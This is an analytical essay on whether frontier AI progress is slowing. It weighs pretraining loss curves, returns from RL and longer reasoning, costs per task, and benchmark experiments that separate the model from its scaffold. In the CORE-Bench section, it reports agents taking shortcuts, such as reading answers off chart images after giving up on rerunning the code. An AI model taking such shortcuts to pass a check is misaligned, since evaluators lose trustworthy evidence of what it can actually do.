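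The calculation is fragile, because a floor of 0.6 would raise the requirement to between 36 and 60 times, and the exponents come from other data. But it shows OpenAI could have produced the bend without a change in the speed of research.

GPT-4.5 fits this pattern less well, because OpenAI did complete a large pretraining run during the two years in question, and the model reached a lower loss than others from around the same time. But OpenAI failed to build on that run, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of time or of capacity for experiments.

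gw's account makes a prediction that outsiders can check. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. If the steep part of the curve came from a backlog, the fall should slow toward something like that average once the backlog is gone, and OpenAI's best released model in November 2027 would score about 0.72. If the 2026 pace continues, it would score about 0.61. The unreleased model is already at 0.732, so OpenAI has covered most of the distance to 0.72 in advance. That is a mild point against a quick return to the slow rate.

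### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic answered OpenAI's disclosure with its own on December 4. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law study, is now the company's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a loss curve that goes back to the first Claude model. 机器之心 lists these values:

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test |
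|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | fall 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

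These levels aren't comparable with OpenAI's. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 is less than half that of OpenAI's best unreleased model more than three years later, though Claude 1 was certainly not the better model. The companies test on different text and may divide the total loss by different units. Loss per character, for instance, is several times smaller than the same loss expressed per token. The lowest achievable loss also differs between the tests, so a fall of 0.02 could be a much larger share of the removable loss on one than on the other.

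Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves also differ in shape. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.034 between March 2023 and June 2024, stopped falling for three Sonnet models, and then fell by another 0.029 by April 2026. Techkoll reports that METR concludes Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

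机器之心 describes the Anthropic curve as markedly steeper in 2026, but the values in the table support this less firmly than this wording suggests. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. The released models then barely improved between April and August 2026, from 0.250 to 0.248, before Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 brought the loss down to 0.237. The overall decline since April is at least slightly faster than the earlier rate, but the difference depends on those two models.

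The values for the unreleased models fall much faster, at about 0.05 a year between August and November, but three models over three months are weak evidence of a trend. Adding them to the end of a series of released models also exaggerates the bend in the curve, because Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its released ones. In August, it already had an unreleased model at 0.238, when Fable 5.1 was at 0.248. The table has no values between February 2025 and April 2026, so there may have been a sharp drop in that period that it doesn't show.

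Even the shape of a loss curve depends partly on how a company trains. Kaplan warns that a developer could make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, according to 机器之心. The developer could change how quickly it shrinks the adjustments to the weights near the end of pretraining, or add a training objective besides predicting the next token. Kaplan worried that companies might do this deliberately to stay under an agreed limit. But a company might also make such a change for good technical reasons, and outsiders would see a bump or dip unrelated to the model's quality.

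### Lower loss from runs of modest size

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief architect of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models need. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and many used far fewer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations as the threshold for their rules on frontier models, so many of the models that lawmakers presumably had in mind fall below it.

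Kaplan explains this by saying that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, again according to 机器之心. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run. He also considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need a great deal of it for experiments, for generating training data and for RL. A developer whose final training run is modest may therefore still have spent heavily on the research behind it.

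This matters for the limits reading because people often treat pretraining and bigger runs as the same thing. A company can also improve pretraining by getting more from each operation, and experiments by other groups suggest how much room there has been to do so. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they cut compute by a factor of about 44 over six years, or nearly 1.9 a year.

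Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of McCandlish's threshold, so the numbers may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han expect careful text selection to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre material. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible, because training at that scale tends to break down in ways that small experiments don't reveal.

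*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic, an AI startup, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, then beat every open base model on tests of perplexity.

If most of the gains have come from better data, a shortage of data remains the most likely reason for pretraining to stall. Patel and Han point out that the internet isn't producing another internet's worth of text, and that selecting more carefully from a fixed supply can only help so much. Much then depends on whether AI-generated text can extend the supply, which OpenAI reportedly had difficulty with on Orion in 2024. Patel and Han did not test this, and they say they have no active reason to think the gains are limited. The falling losses of 2026 suggest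 that developers have found some way around the shortage for now, though neither company's curve shows how.

### Was the plateau a limit of the method?

The plateau in OpenAI's pretraining loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 looks mostly specific to OpenAI. The company's internal chart could have suggested at the time that pretraining had reached its limit, but later data make that conclusion hard to defend. OpenAI then reduced its loss on the same test by more in one year than it had in the previous three. Anthropic's loss had fallen during much of the period when OpenAI's was flat. GPT-4.5 also had a lower loss than the models released just before and after it, so a larger run still helped during the plateau.

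The nearly flat loss may be partly a choice rather than a failure of execution. A developer can use better methods either to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller model that takes less compute to run. Patel and Han note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla recipe suggests for their size, to save compute later during RL and everyday use. A company that does this can make progress for years while its loss stays almost constant. Small models became especially attractive with OpenAI's turn to reasoning models, which produce far more text per answer. The published curve would look the same whether developers made this choice or tried to scale and failed, as gw describes.

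The Orion reports may still have been right about Orion. OpenAI's unreleased model reached a loss of 0.732, so the lowest achievable loss on OpenAI's test must be below that. GPT-4's loss was 0.91, so at least 0.178 of it could be removed. If GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4, the Chinchilla exponents imply that its loss should have been at least 0.053 lower, but it was about 0.034 lower.

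That is a shortfall, which fits what employees told reporters, but the estimate depends on an assumed increase in compute and on exponents from other data. The change of tokenizer could also hide some of the gain. If the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into just 3% fewer tokens, that would account for the smallest possible shortfall, although assuming a lower loss floor would bring the shortfall back.

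This gives some support to a narrow version of L1, that one very large run using the data and techniques of 2024 probably improved less than the scaling law predicted. There is no comparable sign of a shortfall in 2026. A proper test would plot loss against training compute instead of dates, as Raschka would like to see, because part of OpenAI's recent improvement may have come from a very large increase in compute. McCandlish's figure makes that explanation less likely for Anthropic.

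L2 fits the evidence less well. It predicts that loss will fall more slowly than the scaling law implies and that better methods won't make up the difference. But in 2026 loss fell faster than before at OpenAI and at least as fast as before at Anthropic.

Loss curves are limited evidence of capability, since models with equal losses can differ greatly in capability, and the main capability indexes show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Reductions in loss may therefore add less capability than they used to. The curves rule out a general failure of pretraining, but they don't show how much capability improves as loss falls.

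## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a developer does after pretraining, so pairs of models with nearly equal loss provide a natural test of the gains from RL and longer reasoning. Kaplan compared several such pairs on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The scores below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own test) | AECI score |
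|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's but scored only 10 points higher. In this period, work after pretraining added more than twice as many points as a big increase in pretraining scale.

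Lorica credits RL with much of o3's gain, but the scores can't separate the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 and o3 write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gained 7 points on its predecessor, compared with 3 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A difference of 3 points may mean little. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) warns that the AECI results come from different evaluation set-ups, but these are unlikely to explain a difference of 22 points.

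RL and longer reasoning were clearly a new source of gains. But the newest model in the table dates from April 2025, so these pairs can't show whether those gains continued in 2026.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov's regression covers a later period, from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov took all reasoning models that had an available base model and a score on Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI. He left out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on his machine. To the remaining 19 open-weight models he fitted the equation

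ECI score = a + b·(loss of the base model) + c·(release date)

The constant c measures how much higher a model scores than one with the same loss released a year earlier. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

Ivanov then used Epoch AI's method and found that the best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52% (confidence interval 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss. If the result also holds for closed models, an end to improvements in pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

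All 19 were already reasoning models, so the 6.9 points don't include the initial jump from adding reasoning. This makes the figure better evidence of a continuing source of gains than Kaplan's pairs. But the equation assumes a constant rate. If post-training had added points quickly in 2025 and slowly in 2026, Ivanov would still have found a single average, and 19 models are too few to estimate each year's rate reliably.

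Ivanov doesn't know how likely the result is to transfer to closed models, especially if a cap on loss left developers with only post-training and inference to improve. It may also fail to transfer because open-weight developers can copy methods that closed companies have already worked out, so part of their 6.9 points may come from catching up. Closed companies may also spend far more on RL and be further into its diminishing returns.

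The share can be even higher at a closed company. Don't Worry About the Vase puts it at nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Ord's argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, as compute increases about a hundredfold. With 100 times the inference compute, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 times the RL training compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. In other words,

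equivalent increase in inference compute = √(increase in RL compute)

Ten times the RL training is therefore worth about 3.2 times the inference compute.

Ord found the same pattern in later models. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised accuracy on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1, which needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. On tests of programming and science, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL compute that model used. Ord notes only that another tenfold increase would fit the pattern.

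Early increases in RL still added almost nothing to total training compute, because developers started with so little RL. The next table shows this for a model whose pretraining took 100 units of compute. Ord estimates that the increase in RL from each row to the next brings the same benefit as using 3.2 times as many reasoning tokens.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
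| From 1 to 10 | From 101 to 110 | 1.09 times |
| From 10 to 100 | From 110 to 200 | 1.8 times |
| From 100 to 1,000 | From 200 to 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | From 1,100 to 10,100 | 9.2 times |

In July 2025, xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute. To reach that, xAI would have to replace every chip in its data center with five new data centers, and then use five years of the world's electricity.

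### What this does to the cost of a task

A developer pays for RL once, but pays for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. Suppose, with invented prices, that a developer has spent $100 million on RL and that each task costs 10 cents to answer. The developer wants a gain that would take either 3.2 times the reasoning tokens or ten times the RL. Longer reasoning would add about 22 cents to the cost of every task. More RL would add $900 million to the cost of training, but nothing to the cost of each task if the answers stay the same length.

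The two options cost the same after about 4.2 billion tasks. A product that handles 100 million tasks a day would reach that number in six weeks, so RL can still be worth buying long after it stops being nearly free. The next tenfold increase would cost another $9 billion and take 42 billion tasks to pay off. Once a developer can't raise that much, it has to rely on longer reasoning, and the cost per task climbs quickly. Three more gains of the same size would raise it from 10 cents to about $3.20.

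Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) looked for signs that this was already happening. He used a METR chart that shows how a model's time horizon grows with spending per task. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a human would need to do it, then compared the resulting hourly rate with $120 for a software engineer.

At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40. Near the limits of what the models could do, the hourly cost rose to $13 for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3 on tasks of an hour and a half, half of which it would fail. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that the growth in time horizons came partly from unsustainable spending.

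He acknowledged that the chart covers few models, that he didn't plot cost against release date, and that METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's. Their true costs could be several times lower.

Another problem with the method is that the chart shows each model's spending limit per task, which is often far more than the model needed. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours, because the horizon also depends on its successes at much longer tasks. But when it succeeded at a task of one to two hours, the median cost was only $1.29.

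METR's records of individual runs, priced at public rates, suggest that costs have risen roughly in proportion to task length. When a model succeeds at a task near its 50% time horizon, it typically costs about 3% as much as a person would, and that percentage hasn't risen from one leading model to the next. Since 2024, time horizons have doubled about every three months, even when runs that cost more than 1/32 of the human price are excluded.

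These figures somewhat understate the models' costs, since they count only successes, and models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the real cost per success is 6% of the human cost. The share would be higher for some early reasoning models, including o1 and o3, which spent heavily on failed attempts. Even so, the run-by-run costs are better evidence than Ord's hourly rates, and they give little support to the idea that higher spending per hour of work produced the trend.

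### Did RL give a one-time boost?

A related argument is that RL gave a one-time boost, because RL compute can grow faster than total compute only until it catches up with pretraining compute.

Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, and RL compute rises from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in two years. RL compute then grows about 28-fold a year during the catch-up and fourfold a year afterwards. If each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain, RL's yearly contribution falls by almost 60% after the catch-up. Progress would get ahead of its old trend, perhaps by less than a year, and then continue at roughly the old pace. This is a milder prediction than L2, because the old pace was fast.

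Results up to November 2026 don't show a return to the earlier, slower pace. nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and that the rate was roughly constant after each speedup. OpenAI's faster pace has lasted about two years, which is long for a one-time boost.

But pretraining may at some point have replaced RL as the main source of improvement. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss, which Cotra and Denain date to February 2026, could hide a shrinking contribution from RL. The period before that is more informative about RL, because OpenAI's models kept improving for about a year after o1 while its loss was nearly flat.

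Anthropic's case is harder to interpret. If its break was the same RL speedup arriving a year late, as nostalgebraist suspects, its current pace may still be temporary. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment of the company, which leans toward a different cause. METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thinks AI's own help with research probably explains most of the increase. It saw no strong diminishing returns. However, about a year of faster progress is too short to rule out a late RL speedup.

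### What experiments on RL scaling have found

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two formulas for how a model's score, R, rises with RL compute, C. In the simpler one, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The other, from Khatri and colleagues, is an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

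Both formulas fit the measured results almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, because the middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line. For example, a model that starts at 20 with a ceiling of 80, a C_mid of 100 and a B of 1 scores about 25 at 10 units of compute, 50 at 100 and 75 at 1,000. A straight line through these scores reaches 99 at 10,000 units, but the S-curve reaches only 79.

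So straight lines like Ord's can't show how close a ceiling is. In the experiments, predictions for up to twice the measured compute were very reliable in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning. Doubling compute is a small step for companies that plan increases in factors of ten. According to the paper, the plateau usually lies far beyond what most research groups can afford. Frontier developers have the largest RL budgets and would probably reach it first.

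A better base model can also raise the ceiling. Ord's estimates come mainly from o1 and o3, whose base models had almost identical losses, so they measure the effect of adding more RL to much the same base. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for RL grows predictably with the compute available. A developer with ten times the RL compute should therefore use some of it to train a larger model, rather than using it all to train the same model for longer.

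Shen and colleagues cite theoretical work explaining why the base model is so important. RL can only reward good answers that the model already produces sometimes. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a batch of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of containing a correct answer, so the model learns nothing from most batches. If better pretraining raises its success rate to one in 100, the chance rises to 47%.

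Their own chess experiments fit this. Longer pretraining kept raising the chance that at least one of many attempts at a puzzle would succeed. They also cite a study in which gains from post-training leveled off as compute for pretraining and RL increased, so a better base model doesn't guarantee that RL will keep producing gains.

Still, Ord's forecast of slower progress assumed that pretraining had stalled as well, and the losses Pachocki published in November 2026 undercut that assumption. Ord may be right about how much compute it takes to improve a fixed base model with RL, but base models are now improving too.

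### What exhaustion would look like

Judging whether gains from RL and longer reasoning are running out requires tracking a model's score at a fixed cost per task as well as its best score, because a developer can often raise the best score by spending more on each task.

| Score at a fixed cost per task | Best score at any cost | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Training still makes models more capable |
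| Flat | Rising | Gains come only from spending more on each task, as Ord expects |
| Rising | Flat | Models get cheaper but can't do anything new |
| Flat | Flat | RL and longer reasoning have both stopped helping |

The pattern in the last row would be strong evidence for L2 if it appeared on difficult new tests and persisted after developers applied RL to a better base model. On an old test, scores may be flat only because models already answer nearly everything correctly. The comparison should also use a fixed amount of compute where possible, since a price cut can make a model look better without any improvement in training.

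If only RL's contribution were fading, that would be harder to spot while pretraining is improving. The clearest sign would be if repeating Ivanov's regression on newer models gave less than his 6.9 points a year.

METR's run-by-run costs fit the first row, although they don't cover the models of late 2026. If costs started growing faster than capability, the change would be visible well before AI became more expensive than people. For example, if time horizons tripled each year while the cost of a task at the horizon grew ninefold, the hourly cost would triple each year. A model that started at 3% of the human price would reach 27% after two years and pass 100% early in the fourth year.

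## Experiments that separate the scaffold from the model

The scaffold is the easiest of the four main inputs to study on its own, because researchers can change it without retraining the model. They run one model in several scaffolds, then several models in one scaffold. Suppose an old model in an old scaffold solves 40% of a set of tasks, and a new model in a new scaffold solves 70%. If the new model solves 60% in the old scaffold, the better model accounts for 20 of the 30 points and the better scaffold for the other 10.

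Such experiments can test three accounts of what scaffolds do:

| What scaffolds do | New models in an unchanged scaffold | Benefit of a better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Make up for stalled models | Barely improve | Supplies a growing share of progress |
| Support weak models until training replaces the support | Improve | Shrinks as models improve |
| Give strong models more to work with | Improve | Grows as models improve |

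Only the first row fits L2, so the middle column matters most.

### Code repair

Guo and colleagues collected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in Python projects that uses hidden tests to check each fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of the tasks with its worst scaffold and 53.6% with its best, a range of 20 points. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%, or 4.4 points.

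Neither range is a clean comparison, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that newer models can do what the scaffold used to do. The 33.6% entry carries the date of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, while the other entries that specify a version use the improved one from October 2024 (called Claude 3.6 Sonnet in earlier tables). Without the June entry, the Sonnet range is 49.0% to 53.6%, hardly wider than the one for Opus. The Opus range also mixes two models, since 73.2% is for Opus 4 and the higher scores are for Opus 4.5.

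Comparing scaffolds one model at a time is more reliable. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with scores from the public leaderboard, using mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, as the baseline. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent systems and describes mini-SWE-agent as the minimal case, with a simple loop, a command line as its only tool and no way to delegate work. Claude Code, by contrast, has 43 tools.

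| Model | Solved with mini-SWE-agent | Gain from SWE-agent | Gain from OpenHands | Gain from "Tools" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 points (20%) | 13.6 points (29%) | 10.4 points (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 4.1 points (12%) | 5.5 points (16%) | 7.5 points (21%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | no result | no result | 5.6 points (17%) |

The percentages in brackets are each gain as a share of the tasks that the model failed with mini-SWE-agent. This corrects for the benchmark's ceiling, which can shrink the gain in points even when the scaffold is just as useful. For example, a scaffold that fixes a quarter of a model's failures adds 12.5 points if the model already solves half the tasks, but only 5 if it solves 80%.

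With this correction, SWE-agent and OpenHands still helped Claude Sonnet 4 only a little over half as much as they helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benefit of "Tools" was nearly the same for those two models and somewhat lower for Opus 4.

Hu and colleagues also ran ten open-weight models, five from Qwen and five from DeepSeek, on 300 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. They compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a much more elaborate scaffold. OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. The strongest DeepSeek model scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. It still failed about two-thirds of the tasks, so the difference is unlikely to be small because scores were near the benchmark's maximum.

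Scores in an unchanged scaffold are the most direct test of L2. In Guo and colleagues' collection, scores in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, rose 24 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (52.8%) to Opus 4.5 (76.8%), and Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%. The best listed score in any scaffold rose 14.5 points between the first two models, from 66.4% to 80.9%. Better scaffolds supplied none of this improvement, since their lead over the minimal one shrank from 13.6 points to 4.1.

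The models used different reasoning settings, which makes the comparison less exact. With medium reasoning, Opus 4.5 still solved 74.4% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 21.6 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evidence from code repair is therefore clearly against the first row of the table. Hu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models specifically on such tasks, which would reduce the need for a scaffold. The evidence from other kinds of work is less clear.

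### Scaffolds that only strong models can use

On ProgramBench, an agent has to write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. In a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest model in each family, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On all 200 tasks, switching to OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%. On code repair, by contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost nothing from OpenCode.

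Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, found that weak models gain little from written instructions because they often fail to load or follow them. In their experiments, a language model studied an agent's earlier attempts and wrote instructions, called skills, that the agent could load during later tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the most helpful skills added 4.4 points for the weak Qwen3-32B, 19.3 for the stronger Qwen3-235B and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. On SkillsBench, another benchmark, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When it did load one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus.

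Opus solved 25.6% of the SkillsBench tasks without the new skills and gained only 5.8 points with them. Lin and colleagues think it gained little because it was near the ceiling, but that can't be the whole reason, since it failed almost three quarters of the tasks without the skills. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 15.1 points from a starting score of 5.8%. Much of what the skills explained may not have been new to Opus.

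So the same scaffold can be too complicated for a weak model, useful to a stronger one and mostly redundant for an even stronger one. How capable a model must be to reach each stage depends on the task, so scaffold benefits can shrink on code repair while they grow on ProgramBench.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested whether scaffolds matter less for better models. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, many of which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, a single loop that alternates between reasoning and action. The second made a plan and then carried it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Before collecting any data, Starace registered the prediction that the gap between the best and worst scaffolds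 would be smaller for frontier models than for weaker ones.

The prediction held for the Claude models on the easier questions. With attempts that failed because of a software fault left out, the gap was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. But on the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest Claude model was the most sensitive to its scaffold. A statistical test across all five models also contradicted the prediction. The Opus gap on the harder questions is uncertain, because it falls from 28 points to 14 if the faulty attempts count as wrong answers.

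Differences in the scaffolds' tools, rather than in how they organize the work, could also explain much of the 28-point gap. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Those two, whose tools were identical, helped Opus by almost the same amount. Starace's results still show that scaffold effects don't reliably disappear as models improve.

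### Why large gaps between scaffolds remain

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites even larger gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which ran models in two scaffolds on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent but 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 points apart. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a similar test of six open-source scaffolds, in which one lightweight model's results varied by up to 44 points.

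Leading models can be much closer together than this. On SWE-bench Pro, six of them scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in that scaffold, and it reached 55.4% in Claude Code.

Zhang and colleagues argue that when models are about equally capable, the scaffold often affects results more than the model does. To test this, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 code repair tasks. Changing the scaffold moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, which means the typical difference was about 2.8 times as large, since variance is based on squared differences.

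But they chose these models because their coding scores were nearly equal, and designed the scaffolds to be very different. The simplest was a bare loop, and the most elaborate checked its own work and recovered from errors. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) instead compares three models of very different ability in two simple scaffolds, over more than 25,000 runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Both results depend heavily on what the researchers chose to compare, so neither shows in general whether models or scaffolds matter more.

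Large gaps between scaffolds don't show that models have stalled, either. HAL's results mainly show how much of a good model's ability a badly matched scaffold can waste. The gaps would support L2 only if models had also stopped improving within a single scaffold, and they haven't on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Guo and colleagues found 20 models there with results in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. But within one scaffold, Terminus 2, scores rose from 35.2% with GPT-5 to 54.0% with GPT-5.2 and 64.7% with GPT-5.3-Codex.

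### When the two effects don't add up

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the contributions of the model and the scaffold can be added. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. The paper studies CORE-Bench, whose current version has 39 tasks in which agents rerun the code behind published research and report a result.

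| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | 51.3% |

Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 adds nothing in OpenCode, 2.6 points in Claude Code and 17.9 points in CORE-Agent. Moving from OpenCode to CORE-Agent adds nothing for Opus 4.5, adds 17.9 points for Opus 4.6 and lowers GPT-5.4's score by a third of the benchmark's total. Starting from Opus 4.5 in OpenCode, changing only the model or only the scaffold adds nothing, but changing to Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent adds 17.9 points, so there is no correct way to divide that gain between model and scaffold.

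These numbers are rough, since 17.9 points is only seven tasks and the reasoning settings varied between runs. But records of the runs help explain the worst result. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read answers from images of charts in 56% of its runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Agents often did this after giving up on running the original code, and in those cases they were right only about half the time.

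Equal scores can also hide differences in which tasks a model solves. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved in at least one scaffold, so no task was strictly beyond either model.

CORE-Bench also shows that near-perfect benchmark scores can mislead. When scores on an earlier 45-task version approached 100%, Nadgir and colleagues examined the agents' records and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Every agent fails a task if its answer key is wrong, and agents that can't do the work may still pass if there is a shortcut. Both flaws make scaffolds look more alike than they are, and an observer could mistake that similarity for absorption.

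### Training the scaffold's job into the model

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested whether a model can absorb the benefit of a scaffold, rather than inferring it from leaderboards. They put a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in a scaffold that collects many proposed solutions to a mathematics problem and combines them in stages. With 85 calls to the model per problem, it reached 43.6% accuracy. They then trained the same model on transcripts of this process and had it answer in a single pass, where its accuracy leveled off near 36%. Training more of the model's weights added only 2.2 points, but a larger, 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

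A single pass is limited because it does a fixed amount of computation. Suppose the task is to decide whether a chain of one-way roads leads from one town to another. In a scaffold, the model only has to answer whether a road leads directly from one town to the next. The scaffold keeps a list of the towns it has reached and continues until it reaches the destination or runs out of roads. This takes more steps on a bigger map, but the model's number of layers stays the same.

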